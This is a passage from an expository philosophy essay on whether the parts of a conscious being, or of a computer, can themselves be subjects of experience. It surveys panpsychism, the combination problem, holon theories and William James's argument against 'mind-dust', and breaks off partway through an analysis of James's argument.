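# Can the Parts of a Machine Be Subjects? Nested Wholes, Composition and Partial Minds

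## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers of mind ask whether the parts of a conscious being can have experiences of their own, and whether those experiences could add up to the experience of the whole. They discuss these questions mostly in the literature on panpsychism, the view that experience is a basic and widespread feature of the physical world. Philosophers who reject panpsychism face these questions too, because anyone with a theory of which physical systems are conscious has to apply it to the smaller systems inside them.

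A desktop computer and a human body are useful test cases because both have parts within parts. The computer contains a circuit board, which carries a chip with billions of transistors, each made of atoms. The body contains a brain with two hemispheres, each containing neurons (nerve cells), which are made of molecules, which are made of atoms. A pile of sand is made of grains, and the grains are made of atoms, but there is nothing between the grain and the pile that anyone would pick out as a thing. Silicon atoms occur in both ordinary sand and the chip, so anyone who credits a silicon atom with some faint experience must do so in both places. They must then decide whether anything larger than the atom, in the pile or in the computer, has experience too.

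### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A subject is something that has experiences, which means there is something it is like to be it. Discussions of subjects and their parts often treat three different questions as one.

- Can a part of a conscious whole be a subject? A woman is awake and looking at a red book. Does her left hemisphere, or a single neuron in it, have an experience as well?
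- Can a part of an unconscious whole be a subject? Suppose the computer has no experiences at all. Might one of its transistors, or an atom in a transistor, still have some?
- Can several subjects make up a further subject? Suppose each of the woman's neurons has some dim experience. Could the neurons together make up the woman who sees the book?

Unconscious wholes with conscious parts are easy to find. In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2016) gives the example of a car and its driver. The driver is conscious, but the system they form presumably has no consciousness of its own. So proving that the desktop computer has no experiences would not prove that nothing inside it has any. Many panpsychists think of rocks this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Panpsychism*, a panpsychist can deny that a rock has any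 mental properties while holding that its fundamental parts do.

The car example doesn't settle whether the parts of a conscious being can themselves be conscious. Hilary Putnam, who in the 1960s defended the idea that mental states are functional states of an organism, could easily have accepted the example of the conscious driver. But *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (Schwitzgebel, 2014) reports that he also held that no organism capable of feeling pain has parts separately capable of feeling it.

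A conscious part inside a conscious whole also doesn't show that subjects can combine to form another subject. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a traveller who inhales a tiny conscious organism, which then takes over a role in the normal working of her brain. If she stays conscious, she is a subject with another subject among her parts. But she was conscious before she inhaled it, and nothing in the story requires her own neurons to have experiences.

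Two versions of panpsychism separate the questions more systematically. Gregg Rosenberg and Godehard Brüntrup hold that small subjects in the brain cause and sustain a human mind and continue to exist alongside it. On that view the woman has subjects among her parts but does not consist of them, because her mind is a further and equally basic thing. William Seager and Hedda Hassel Mørch hold that the small subjects fuse into the human mind and cease to exist. On their view several subjects yield one, and the resulting woman has no subjects among her parts.

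If subjects make up a larger subject as bricks make up a house, all existing at the same time, then a conscious whole has conscious parts. The converse does not hold, as Block's traveller shows.

### Subjects, parts and heaps

There is "something it is like" to be a thing if it has any experience, however simple. A subject need not think, speak, remember, or know that it is a subject. A mouse presumably qualifies, and Schwitzgebel's examples of things that presumably do not are a toy robot and a bowl of chicken soup. Contemporary panpsychists who call an electron a subject mean that it has some extremely simple experience. The caricature in which electrons have hopes and quarks suffer from existential angst, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses, confuses experience with thought.

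In this debate, a part is a proper part, meaning something less than the whole that contains it. A part of a part is also a part of the whole. For example, a transistor is part of a chip and the chip is part of a computer, so the transistor is part of the computer. But if a whole has experiences, it does not obviously follow that its parts do, or the reverse, which is why the questions above are hard.

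Philosophers also distinguish wholes from heaps. A heap is a collection with no organisation that makes it one thing. A pile of sand can be divided into two smaller piles, but if a computer is sawn in half, neither half computes. This shows that the computer has some kind of organisation, but philosophers disagree about whether it is the kind that could make the computer a single subject.

Something can be a single whole even if its parts don't touch. Schwitzgebel grants that a left shoe, the Eiffel Tower and the rings of Saturn hardly amount to an entity. But he then describes an imaginary sea creature, as intelligent as a human, whose brain is distributed across a thousand detachable tentacles that communicate by light signals. Even when its tentacles are scattered across the sea, its thinking is fully integrated and it reports a single stream of experience. He concludes that requiring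 physical contact between the parts is mere prejudice. His argument requires only that such a creature is possible.

### Nesting and unity

Two subjects nest when one is part of the other. If the woman and her left hemisphere are both subjects, they nest. A conscious driver in an unconscious car is not an example, because the car is not a subject. Two conscious people in the same room are not an example either, because neither is part of the other. An anti-nesting principle says that nesting cannot occur. In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015), François Kammerer sums up the idea as the claim that a conscious whole cannot have conscious parts. If the woman is conscious, the principle implies that neither her hemisphere nor any nation or crowd she belongs to is conscious.

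The unity of consciousness is the fact that the experiences a person has at one time come together as one experience. *What is the Unity of Consciousness?* (Bayne and Chalmers, 2003) starts with someone who, all at once, sees a red book and a green tree, hears birds, and feels slight hunger and a sharp pain in the shoulder. These experiences are distinct, because the person could have seen the book without hearing the birds, but they seem to be aspects of a single encompassing state.

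Bayne and Chalmers distinguish several meanings of "unity". Two experiences have subject unity when the same subject has both at the same time. All of a subject's experiences at a time have subject unity by definition, so saying that they do is uninformative. Two experiences have subsumptive unity when a single state of consciousness includes both and is itself an experience, not just a list of experiences. The substantive claim, which they call the unity thesis, is that all of a subject's conscious states at a time are necessarily unified in some such way. They find the thesis plausible but are not certain of it.

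They also distinguish access unity from phenomenal unity. Two states have access unity when the subject can use their contents together in a report, an inference or an action. They have phenomenal unity when there is something it is like to be in both at once. The difference matters for machines because a computer's ability to combine camera and microphone readings in one output doesn't settle whether it experiences anything.

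The strength of the unity thesis depends on what counts as a subject. *On Bayne and Chalmers' Phenomenal Unity Thesis* (2020) objects that the standard formulation never specifies this, and argues that every plausible definition makes the thesis trivially true. The objection has force for questions about parts. If a brain hosts two streams of experience with no experience in common, someone who counts one subject per unified stream will find two subjects, and the thesis will hold only because of how they were counted. Counting one subject per human being instead gives a single subject with a divided consciousness. Defining a subject simply as something that has experiences leaves this choice open, and evidence about actual brains has to bear on it.

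### Why panpsychists and materialists both face the question

The Italian philosopher Francesco Patrizi coined the word "panpsychism" in the sixteenth century from the Greek for "all" and "soul". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism*, most panpsychists in history have held that literally all things have some mind-like quality. Current defenders usually claim only that experience is fundamental and found throughout nature. If the fundamental things are the smallest ones, as is commonly assumed, then some kinds of particle have experience. Panpsychists' main motive is the difficulty of explaining consciousness from ingredients that lack it. They argue that neuroscientists have uncovered many of the mechanisms behind behaviour without explaining why any experience accompanies them, so it may be better to explain human consciousness by a simpler consciousness in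 the brain's constituents. They also argue that physics describes how an electron behaves but not what it is in itself, and they propose that its intrinsic nature is experience.

Anyone who accepts this has to explain how a vast number of tiny subjects relate to one large one, the person. David Skrbina asks in *Panpsychism in history*: if the atoms or cells in my body are conscious, how do their consciousnesses relate to "me"? And if the silicon atom and the woman are both subjects, we also need to know whether the things of intermediate size, such as the molecule, the neuron and the chip, are subjects too.

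Materialists hold that a person is conscious because matter whose smallest parts have no experience is organised in the right way. They must then say which organisation is right, and any answer is liable to fit more things than they intended. Schwitzgebel argues that the United States, taken as a physical thing with people among its parts, has all the features that materialists usually regard as marks of consciousness, such as self-monitoring, complex information processing and goal-directed behaviour. He concludes that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

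Another of his imaginary species raises the difficulty within a single body. These aliens look like woolly mammoths, but their heads and humps contain ten million insects instead of neurons. Each insect has its own sense organs and nervous system, and the interactions among the insects produce an animal that learns English, enjoys Shakespeare and holds political office. A materialist who judges by behaviour and organisation has good reason to call the animal conscious, and one who thinks a modest nervous system is enough for some experience has reason to say the same of the insects. Neither standard is restricted to one level, so the materialist has to check whether any real hemisphere or neuron is also a subject. The example does not settle this, since a hemisphere might fail a standard that the insects pass.

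In his blog post *Kammerer's New Anti-Nesting Principle*, Schwitzgebel (2015) describes two options for a materialist who attributes consciousness to individual people and animals but not to groups or parts of individuals. Either individuals have a structural feature, plausibly necessary for consciousness, that groups and parts lack, or consciousness does not nest for some other reason. He allows one exception, that the conscious part of a person might be the whole brain. The choice is much the same for the desktop computer. Someone who thinks a suitably organised machine could be conscious needs to explain why consciousness should be attributed to the machine rather than to one of its chips or the network it belongs to.

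### The combination problem, and four positions on it

The combination problem is the problem of explaining how small subjects or experiences could together make up one larger subject or experience. William Seager named it in 1995. In *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, David Chalmers divides it according to three aspects of experience: its subject, its particular qualities and its structure.

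The subject combination problem is the problem of explaining how small subjects could make up a large one. Its sharpest form, the subject-summing problem, rests on the idea that any group of subjects could, it seems, exist without any further subject. If so, the existence of the small subjects does not guarantee that the large one exists.

The quality combination problem is the problem of explaining how simple qualities could make up the colours, smells and sounds of human experience. Physics recognises only a handful of fundamental properties. If each corresponds to one basic quality of experience, the panpsychist has to explain everything a person can see, taste or feel in terms of very few basic qualities.

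The structure combination problem concerns how experience is arranged. A visual field has a spatial layout, and experience as a whole divides into senses. The physical structure of the brain looks quite different, even though on many panpsychist views both structures come from the brain's smallest parts.

Chalmers says that a satisfactory solution must deal with all of these, and he adds others, including the boundary problem of why a person's consciousness stops where it does. Whether a hemisphere or a transistor could be a subject depends mainly on the subject version. Even a complete theory of how the redness of the book arises from simpler qualities would not settle whether anything smaller than the woman was having an experience.

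Some of these difficulties extend beyond panpsychism. Angela Mendelovici argues in *Panpsychism's combination problem is a problem for everyone* that every theory of mind has to explain how experiences become unified, how mental states acquire their structure and how new ranges of qualities appear. But a materialist who denies that neurons have experiences has no small subjects to combine, and has to explain instead how a subject can arise from things that are not subjects.

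The debate over subjects and their parts has four positions. Some philosophers hold that nature consists of wholes within wholes, which the writer Arthur Koestler named "holons". On their view, each natural whole, from the atom through the cell to the animal, is a subject, while a pile of sand is only a collection of subjects. Others, drawing on an argument William James published in 1890, reply that parts unaware of one another's experiences can never make up a subject. Defenders of combination hold that small subjects make up larger ones while remaining subjects themselves. Supporters of integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a system's irreducible causal power over itself, accept a rule called exclusion, under which only the most integrated of any set of overlapping systems is a subject.

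## The view that natural wholes are subjects at every level

### Koestler's holons and Simon's watchmakers

The novelist and journalist Arthur Koestler introduced the word "holon" in *The Ghost in the Machine* (1967). He combined the Greek *holos*, "whole", with the ending of "proton" and "neutron", which suggests a particle. A liver cell is a holon because it runs its own metabolism while doing a job for the liver. Koestler called a hierarchy of holons a "holarchy". According to the online encyclopedia Citizendium's summary of his definition, the holons in a holarchy regulate themselves by controlling their own parts, depending on controls at higher levels and coordinating with their surroundings.

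Koestler also used the word "holon" for habits, phrases and families, so a thing can be a holon without having any experiences. Goddard, who works with holons too, provisionally accepted that they have a subjective side "all the way down" and then set out to refute that claim.

Koestler took his best-known argument for expecting holons in nature from the economist Herbert Simon, who described two watchmakers in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Both make watches of 1,000 parts, and both must often stop to answer the telephone. One assembles each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls to pieces when he puts it down. The other makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a bigger unit, and joins ten bigger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the current unit.

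Suppose that each step carries a 1% chance of interruption. The chance of completing 10 steps without interruption is then 0.99^10, or about 90%, and the chance of completing 1,000 is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. The maker who works in units must complete 111 runs of 10 steps per watch: 100 for the small units, 10 for the bigger ones and one for the watch itself. Including the work lost to interruptions, he needs about 1,200 steps per watch on average, while the other maker needs about 2.3 million.

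The same reasoning applies to molecules, cells and anything else that forms bit by bit and may fall apart along the way. Complicated things that form like this and survive will probably have stable wholes inside them. It doesn't follow that these wholes experience anything, because building a watch from sub-units also raises the odds of finishing it, and a watch has no experiences as far as anyone knows.

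Koestler's own view of consciousness was more modest than the one later writers built on his term. He treated consciousness as a matter of degree that depends on how high in the hierarchy control lies. A driver on a familiar, empty road can drive by habit and think about something else. If she has to overtake in a tight spot, control moves to a higher level and she drives with full attention. In *The Ghost in the Machine*, and again in *Janus* (1978), Koestler used shifts like this to argue for a series of steps between the mechanical and the mindful, rather than a single divide between body and mind. This theory describes how one person's awareness rises and falls, and it doesn't require her driving habit, or the muscles that carry it out, to have experiences of their own.

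### From compound individuals to "depth"

The idea that natural wholes are subjects owes more to process philosophy, which treats events, not lasting objects, as basic. Its most prominent exponent, the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, held that every natural event has a physical side and a mental side. According to Skrbina, the "organic unities" in Whitehead's hierarchy include electrons, protons, molecules and living bodies. Whitehead said that a new event *prehends* earlier ones, or takes them into itself, usually without anything like conscious thought. He summed this up as "the many become one and are increased by one".

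Charles Hartshorne, who developed Whitehead's ideas, asked which collections of things count as individuals. He complained that scientists study crowds, swarms and aggregates, whereas only true individuals have minds. According to Skrbina, Hartshorne thought that a human mind results from a "sympathetic participation" in the feelings of the body's cells, and that the cells owe their sentience to a similar rapport with their atoms. He called an individual that has individuals among its parts a "compound individual". David Ray Griffin, a later process philosopher, adopted the term and contrasted compound individuals with rocks and other aggregates, a contrast that goes back to Leibniz.

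Ken Wilber, an American writer who tries to unite philosophy, psychology and religion, joined this tradition to Koestler's. Coin Curvo (2020) quotes the main passages in *Panpsychism and the Combination Problem*, a master's thesis at the University of Leuven. In *Sex, Ecology, Spirituality*, Wilber writes that reality consists of holons, with no upward or downward limit. In *Integral Psychology*, he agrees entirely with Leibniz, Whitehead, Hartshorne and Griffin that only compound individuals have a characteristic interior, which is roughly what a thing is like from within.

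Wilber dislikes the word "panpsychism". He holds that wholes at every level have interiors, but that no particular kind of interior is found at every level. The kinds he lists run from a "fuzzy something-or-other" through sensation, impulse and image to concepts and reasoning. He also refuses to call himself a "pan-experientialist", which leaves some doubt about whether he thinks an atom has experiences. Coin Curvo uses the word "experience" for every level, for the sake of clarity, and acknowledges that Wilber might object.

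According to Wilber, holons at every level have "depth". A cell contains molecules, which contain atoms, so the cell has more layers than the molecule and therefore more depth. He identifies consciousness in the broadest sense with depth, and calls himself a "pan-depthist". But a desktop computer also has layers within layers, and Wilber does not want to say that it has an interior, so he needs a way to tell which layers count as depth.

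### Holons, heaps and artefacts

Fred Kofman, an economist and consultant, distinguishes four kinds of thing in *Holons, Heaps and Artifacts*, an essay that grew out of conversations with Wilber. He warns that his account may not match Wilber's in every respect.

| Kind of thing | Examples | Source of its organisation | Interior of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual holon | atom, molecule, cell, human being | its own pattern and agency | yes |
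| Social holon | herd, ant colony, company | exchanges among its members | no single one, only what its members share |
| Artefact | bird's nest, cooking pot, computer | its maker | no |
| Heap | dune, rock, puddle | none | no |

Wilber denies that rocks have an interior because a heap has no wholeness or agency of its own, and splitting a rock open only exposes more exterior. He does grant interiors to the rock's atoms, though of one of the very lowest types, because they have a pattern that lasts and resists disturbance. He considers a society more than a heap because its members deal with one another in regular ways, but he thinks it is more loosely organised than an individual and has no "locus of self-awareness". Citizendium illustrates the difference: when a man steps to the left, his heart, lungs and liver all go with him, but an elephant can walk away from its herd.

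On this scheme, the woman looking at her red book is a nested series of individual holons, from her atoms, molecules and cells up to the woman herself. The computer also contains individual holons, since a silicon atom has an interior wherever it is. Kofman arranges chip, processor, computer and network in a hierarchy and grants that each is both a whole and a part, but he denies that they have interiors, because their organisation comes from the people who designed them. The computer would then be an unconscious whole with conscious parts, like a car with a driver in it.

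Kofman makes a thing's experience depend on the origin of its organisation, which is odd. Many computers keep time with a sliver of quartz, which manufacturers usually grow in a pressure vessel. Quartz also forms in rock, and Kofman counts crystals as holons. If the factory crystal is an artefact, it has no interior, while an atom-for-atom duplicate found in rock has one. If the factory crystal has an interior, being man-made doesn't rule one out, and Kofman needs another reason to deny one to the chip. He partly concedes this by calling genetically engineered bacteria "hybrids", part holon and part artefact, and by leaving open what would happen if consciousness could move from carbon to silicon.

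In *The Spectrum of Holons*, Andrew Smith, a writer with a background in molecular biology and neuroscience, challenges the boundaries between all four kinds. Smith starts with Kofman's marks of a social holon: a common affiliation, a pattern of interaction, no localised consciousness and no unified exterior. Smith replies that the molecules in a cell also belong together and interact in patterns. Societies have boundaries, though these change, and many cells in a body affect one another without touching. Nobody knows whether a society or a molecule has localised consciousness. This last reply seems the most damaging, because Kofman can't use consciousness to sort things into kinds and then use those kinds to find out which things are conscious.

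Smith proposes his own three tests for an individual holon: it can reproduce, it can exist outside any larger holon, and it can preserve the properties of its parts. Cells and organisms pass all three. Atoms don't reproduce, but he admits them because they meet the other two conditions. Molecules fail, so he classes them with tissues and societies. A cell preserves the properties of a sodium ion inside it, whereas a hydrogen atom that bonds to carbon in an amino acid can no longer ionise.

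The two also disagree about sand. Kofman says that the pile is a heap but that each grain may be a holon. Smith says that the grain is a heap too, because it is uniform and a tiny piece of it has the same properties as the whole. He sees no sharp line between heaps and social holons, only weaker and stronger interactions. Artefacts are just as hard to distinguish. Kofman says that an enzyme creates an artefact when it joins two molecules into a third. Smith replies that a gene produced the enzyme and another gene produced that gene, so by this standard everything is an artefact. He would use the word only for things that come about other than by reproduction. He accepts the strange result that an animal's teeth, and even its breathing and digestion, are artefacts.

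Kofman has a political motive for separating individuals from societies. He fears that if citizens were parts of a state as cells are parts of a body, rulers could claim the right to sacrifice them, as a person may sacrifice some blood cells for a medical test. He therefore calls a citizen a "member" of society, not a part. Smith dislikes tyranny just as much, but he objects that Kofman is fitting his model to his goals. Smith is right that the danger of a view is no evidence against it. However, his own tests have no clearer connection with experience than Kofman's do. For example, a mule's inability to reproduce makes nobody doubt that it feels pain.

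### Layers of subjects

Even if someone could settle which wholes have interiors, the combination problem would remain. Wilber's answer, in later editions of *The Eye of Spirit*, is that the subject of one stage becomes an object of the next. An object here is anything a subject experiences, physical or not. Wilber credits the idea to Whitehead's philosophy and to developmental psychologists such as Robert Kegan. Coin Curvo could find only two places where Wilber discusses the problem, an endnote and an addendum, and Curvo says that most of the detailed version of the answer is his own rather than Wilber's.

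Each atom in a water molecule has a subject that goes on having its own experience. The molecule's subject experiences the atoms' subjects, but they don't become part of it. If the molecule is part of a cell, the cell's subject experiences the molecule's subject and, through it, the atoms. Repeating this step often enough leads up to the woman. Her cells are among the things she experiences, and through them so is everything at the levels below. Holons make up larger holons at every level, but their subjects form layers and never combine into a larger subject.

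This would spare panpsychists from explaining how many subjects combine into one. The lower subjects also survive, which conflicts with the exclusion rule of integrated information theory. Coin Curvo thinks the layers also help with the other combination problems. A few basic qualities are enough at the start, because each new level of subjects gives the level above it more kinds of thing to experience. Sight and hearing might feel so different because each has, say, a hundred layers beneath it, arranged differently.

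He uses what he calls a "somewhat silly analogy" for the mismatch between the brain's structure and the structure of experience. Imagine four small lenses in a row, two larger lenses that each cover a pair of them, and one still larger lens that covers them all. An observer at the side sees a stack of lenses. Someone looking down from the top sees through them, and what she sees needn't resemble a stack. A scientist who examines a brain is like the observer at the side, and the person whose brain it is looks down from the top.

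Some of this only restates what needs explaining. To show how qualities might combine, Coin Curvo suggests that a subject which experiences a red subject and a white subject could itself be pink. Nothing in the red or the white explains why that subject should be pink rather than, for example, sour. The panpsychist hoped to explain the connection, but this account leaves it as a further fact about the world.

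The layers of subjects continue to the top in the woman but stop early in the computer. The computer's atoms have faint interiors, and perhaps its crystals do too, but these are not objects for any subject that belongs to the chip or the computer. The two physical arrangements differ enormously, but the proposal about layers doesn't explain why only one of them has a subject at the top.

### Awareness of a subject and unity in a subject

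A doctor can be aware that her patient has a toothache without having one herself. If a higher subject is aware of lower ones in this way, the lower subjects' experiences remain their own, and a defender of this view must still explain where the higher subject's own experience comes from. If the higher subject instead feels a lower subject's pain, that pain belongs to two subjects, and the defender must explain how an experience can be private to one subject and also occur in another.

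Coin Curvo replies that the lower subject's experience is private "in a sense" although the higher subject wholly experiences it, because the higher subject sees through the lower one. The lens comparison makes this sound easier than it is, because a lens has no view of its own. The lower subject does, so we still have to ask whether the higher subject also has the lower subject's experience or merely knows what it is.

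People don't seem to experience their neurons, let alone their atoms. Coin Curvo suggests that the intermediate levels smooth out the detail. They could if each level passed on only a blurred version of the one below, but that is hard to reconcile with his claim that each subject wholly experiences the subject beneath it.

The precedents that Wilber cites don't help much, because both concern change over time. In Kegan's psychology, a young child is subject to her impulses. Later she can notice an impulse and decide whether to act on it, so her impulses have become objects for her, but only one person is involved. In Whitehead's philosophy, an event is a subject while it is happening and an object for later events once it is over. Kofman uses the idea this way too when he says that each holon is a junior part of itself at the next instant. But the atoms in a living cell are supposed to be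 subjects at the same time as the cell. A defender could say that the cell experiences its atoms as they were a moment ago. That would restore the parallel with Whitehead, but the cell would then experience only the past states of its parts.

A further difficulty is why a million lower subjects should be objects for one higher subject, rather than for many or for none. Wilber calls each stage a "prehensive unification" of the stages before it, and Coin Curvo infers that the higher subject does the unifying itself. But this assumes that the higher subject is already unified. Coin Curvo adds that the objects might become a single object only when the higher subject is in turn an object for something above it. But Kofman quotes Wilber as saying that, as far as we know, nothing ranks higher than the individual body, so the woman has nothing above her to do this. Coin Curvo also allows that a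 subject may have one experience of many objects without their becoming one object. The woman does see the book and hear the birds together, but his suggestion describes the unity of consciousness without explaining it.

In a later account, Smith explains differently how parts and wholes share experience. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, but only because they receive signals from cells that respond merely to light intensity. If panpsychism is true, Smith says, such a neuron experiences edges, and owes this experience to its place in the network. Only a large population of neurons responds to all the features of a particular face or object. So the complete experience would seem to belong to a network of cells, which by Smith's own tests is a social holon. Wilber denied that social holons have interiors, so he couldn't adopt this account without changing his categories.

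Coin Curvo also states the proposal as a short argument. The subject at one level is an object for the subject at the level above, and each holon has its own subject. Some small holons make up a larger holon. Therefore the small holons' subjects are objects for the larger holon's subject. The conclusion follows, but a critic wants reasons to believe that the larger holon has a subject and that it experiences the smaller ones, and the premises already assume both. Coin Curvo accepts that people may question these premises, and treats them as the framework his solution needs.

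He thinks the framework at least leaves panpsychists with fewer problems, because they no longer have to explain how subjects add up, only when some holons make up a new one. But the subject-summing problem seems to remain. An individual holon has an interior by definition, so asking when a new one exists is also asking when a new subject exists.

### How and when a new interior appears

Coin Curvo quotes Skrbina's objection to Wilber on this point. Skrbina asks how and when a salt molecule's interior appears as sodium and chlorine bond, if the pair had none a moment before, and how the union of separate neurons, each with an interior, creates a new interior for the brain.

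The salt example is even harder than it looks, because a grain of table salt contains no separate molecules. Its sodium and chloride ions form a lattice that can extend indefinitely, with each ion surrounded by six of the other kind. A new subject might belong to a neighbouring pair of ions, to the whole grain or to neither. Kofman's remarks on crystals suggest that it belongs to the grain, but Smith's remarks on uniform materials suggest that the grain is a heap.

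Skrbina can avoid the question because he doesn't limit minds to a favoured class of wholes. In *Participation, organization and mind* (2001), he attributes something analogous to mind to all structured matter, from atoms and rocks to ecosystems and stars. This implies that a rock has a mind, as do its atoms, which is the conclusion Wilber wanted to avoid.

Wilber replies that holons emerge from other holons, each with both an interior and an exterior, and that interiors don't emerge from other interiors. He says this happens when parts become both more differentiated and more integrated. Brüntrup similarly expects a new individual where the complexity of the parts reaches a threshold. Coin Curvo concedes that words such as "complexity" and "integration" are vague enough to hide a gap in the explanation. He reports that Wilber acknowledges the missing account of heaps, social holons and individuals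 as a significant omission. Coin Curvo suggests that integrated information theory could supply a measure of integration, though a defender of layers would have to adopt the measure without the theory's exclusion rule.

The reply also commits Wilber to strong emergence, the view that a whole has properties that nobody could deduce even from complete knowledge of its parts. Panpsychists usually recommend their theory as a way to avoid strong emergence. In *Panpsychism in the West*, Skrbina argues that no particular moment or number of cells can explain when a human fetus acquires a mind, a question with the same form as the one about salt. He concludes that one must be either an emergentist or a panpsychist, but Wilber seems to be both.

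Defenders answer that some kinds of emergence are easier to accept than others. Coin Curvo argues that getting complex experience from simple experience is a smaller step than getting it from no experience at all. This argument has some merit, since the panpsychist doesn't need to explain how experience entered the world. But the panpsychist still has to explain how new subjects arise. If the sodium atom and the chlorine atom are each a subject, the salt is an additional subject, and the existence of the first two doesn't explain it.

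Emergent subjects must also have effects of their own. Wilber and Brüntrup say that a new individual exerts downward causation, influencing its parts in ways the parts alone do not account for. This conflicts with the common assumption that physical events at the smallest scale have sufficient causes at that scale. Wilber tries to avoid the conflict by saying that the lower level determines what is possible, while the higher level affects how probable each possibility is. Brüntrup thinks this could happen without violating the basic laws, provided those laws are indeterministic.

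But quantum mechanics gives a probability for each possible outcome. If a cell's subject changed those probabilities, careful measurement should in principle reveal a departure from the theory. Brüntrup points to entanglement, in which two particles have a joint state that physicists can't reduce to a separate state for each. This is a real case of a whole that is more than the sum of its parts. However, quantum theory already predicts how entangled particles behave, so entanglement isn't an example of a whole changing the probabilities. Physicists have also entangled photons many kilometres apart, and such a pair is a poor model for a cell or an animal.

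The appeal to downward causation has the advantage of suggesting a test. The philosopher Philip Goff, whom Coin Curvo quotes, observes that if emergent wholes have causal powers of their own, nobody could predict their behaviour from their parts alone. Engineers can predict what a working chip will do from the behaviour of its transistors, which gives the defender a better reason to deny the chip an interior than the fact that somebody designed it. But the test applies equally to the woman's cells and to her brain, and no accepted experiment has found either doing something that the physics of its parts does not allow for. She knows that she is conscious without such an experiment. If her brain turned out to be as predictable from its parts as the chip is, the defender would have to admit that a subject can appear without new powers, and could no longer use such powers to find subjects in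 molecules and cells.

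## The objection that parts unaware of one another cannot make a subject

Wilber and Brüntrup expect a new subject to appear when natural wholes join to form a larger whole. An old objection is that subjects cannot make up another subject, however closely they are packed, because each is unaware of what the others experience. William James gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890).

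### James's case against mind-dust

James was attacking the theory that a person's mental states consist of tiny feelings belonging to her atoms or cells. He called this the theory of "mind-stuff" or "mind-dust", and he understood why it attracted people who accepted evolution. They held that brains are old atoms in a new arrangement, so if consciousness first appeared with brains, something other than rearrangement had happened. Calling the first consciousness very faint didn't help, because even a faint consciousness would be something new. The consistent evolutionist therefore gave every atom a speck of consciousness from the start.

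The philosopher Herbert Spencer thought that music was evidence for the theory. People hear taps separately at up to about sixteen a second, but faster taps sound like a continuous tone. Spencer concluded that the tone, which seems simple, consists of many small feelings. James replied that the fusion might happen in the nerves, before there was any feeling. A frog's muscle twitches once for each electric shock if the shocks come slowly, but a rapid series holds it in a steady contraction. In the same way, thousands of pulses from the ear might produce one slow process in the cortex, with one corresponding feeling.

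James also pointed to the effects of cutting nerves. If feelings fused by themselves, they should still fuse across a cut, since the knife divides only nerve tissue. But a man whose auditory centre has lost its connections with the rest of his cortex cannot relate the words he hears to his other ideas. This is good evidence against the view that feelings combine independently of the brain, as is later evidence from patients whose hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. It is weaker evidence against a theory on which feelings combine only where cells interact.

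James's main objection was logical. He wrote that if a hundred feelings were packed as close together as possible, each would still be "shut in its own skin, windowless", and ignorant of the rest. If a consciousness belonging to the whole group appeared, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling. The original hundred might trigger it by some curious law of nature, but nobody could deduce it from them or identify it with them.

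James's other example is a sentence of twelve words. Twelve men are each given one word, and each thinks of his word as hard as he can. Whether they stand in a row or in a tight bunch, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. In a footnote, James quoted a similar case from the philosopher Franz Brentano. A blind man can hear a sound and a deaf man can see a colour, but together they cannot compare the sound with the colour, even if they are Siamese twins.

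James also made the point with arithmetic. He said that claiming an idea of *a* and an idea of *b* make an idea of *a* and *b* together is like claiming that a² + b² equals (a + b)². If a is 2 and b is 3, the first expression equals 13 and the second equals 25. The difference of 12 is 2ab, the only term in the expansion of (a + b)² that contains both letters.

James supported this with a general claim that things combine only by having a joint effect on something else. Muscle fibres, for example, pull together because they are attached to the same tendon. Even water, he held, is just hydrogen and oxygen atoms in new positions, and its new properties are the effects that atoms in those positions have on our senses and on other chemicals. Feelings would likewise need something else to act on in order to combine. James thought that a soul was the least illogical candidate, but he did without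 one in the rest of the book. He said only that a person's whole state of consciousness corresponds to the whole activity of her brain. He admitted that this was awkward by his own standards, because he thought "the whole brain" was merely a name for a great many molecules.

### Earlier versions of the argument

Plotinus argued in the third century, in *Enneads* IV.7, that the soul cannot be a body. He held that whatever perceives a face must take in all its features at once, as the centre of a circle receives lines from every side. If the perceiver were spread out in space, different parts of it would perceive different features, as if I perceived one thing and you another. He didn't think passing messages between the parts would help. If a pain in the toe travelled from part to part until it reached the ruling part of the soul, each part would feel its own pain, and there would be many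 pains instead of one.

Leibniz's mill, from the *Monadology* of 1714, makes a different point from these arguments, though it is often grouped with them. Leibniz imagined a machine that thinks and perceives, enlarged until a visitor could walk around inside it as if it were a mill. The visitor would find parts that push one another and nothing that explains a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to simple substances, which he called monads. He described them as having no windows, the image that James later borrowed. The mill raises the problem of how experience could arise from parts that have none, whereas James's example raises the problem of how the experiences of several parts could add up to another experience.

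The English clergyman Samuel Clarke used both difficulties together in the pamphlets he exchanged with the freethinker Anthony Collins from 1706 to 1708 on whether a system of matter could think. Clarke argued that matter always consists of distinct particles. If every particle is conscious, he said, the system contains many consciousnesses, not one. If no particle is conscious, the system isn't either, because a whole's real qualities, such as size and motion, are sums of qualities of the same kind in its parts.

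Immanuel Kant examined the argument in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), where he called it the "Achilles", or strongest, of the attempts to prove that the soul is simple. He named it the Second Paralogism, using "paralogism" to mean a fallacious inference. According to the argument, if a composite thing had a thought, each of its parts would contain part of the thought. But the words of a verse, distributed among several beings, never make up the whole verse. James's example is much the same, but uses twelve men instead of unspecified beings.

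### Three things "unaware" could mean

We can set out James's argument as follows.

1. The woman with the red book has experiences together. She sees the book and hears the birds in a single experience.
2. If small subjects made her up, each would have its own experience and be unaware of the others' experiences.
3. If several subjects are unaware of one another's experiences, nothing has those experiences together.
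4. If small subjects made her up, she would have no experiences except theirs.
5. Therefore, small subjects do not make her up.

The conclusion follows if "unaware" means the same thing throughout, but there are at least three kinds of mutual awareness that the small subjects might lack.

- *Shared experience*: each part experiences what the others experience. Each of the twelve men would have the other men's thoughts as well as his own.
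- *Shared information*: each part receives information from the others. The men might whisper their words to one another.
- *Joint experience*: something has all the parts' experiences together. This could be the whole group, even if no single man is conscious of more than one word.

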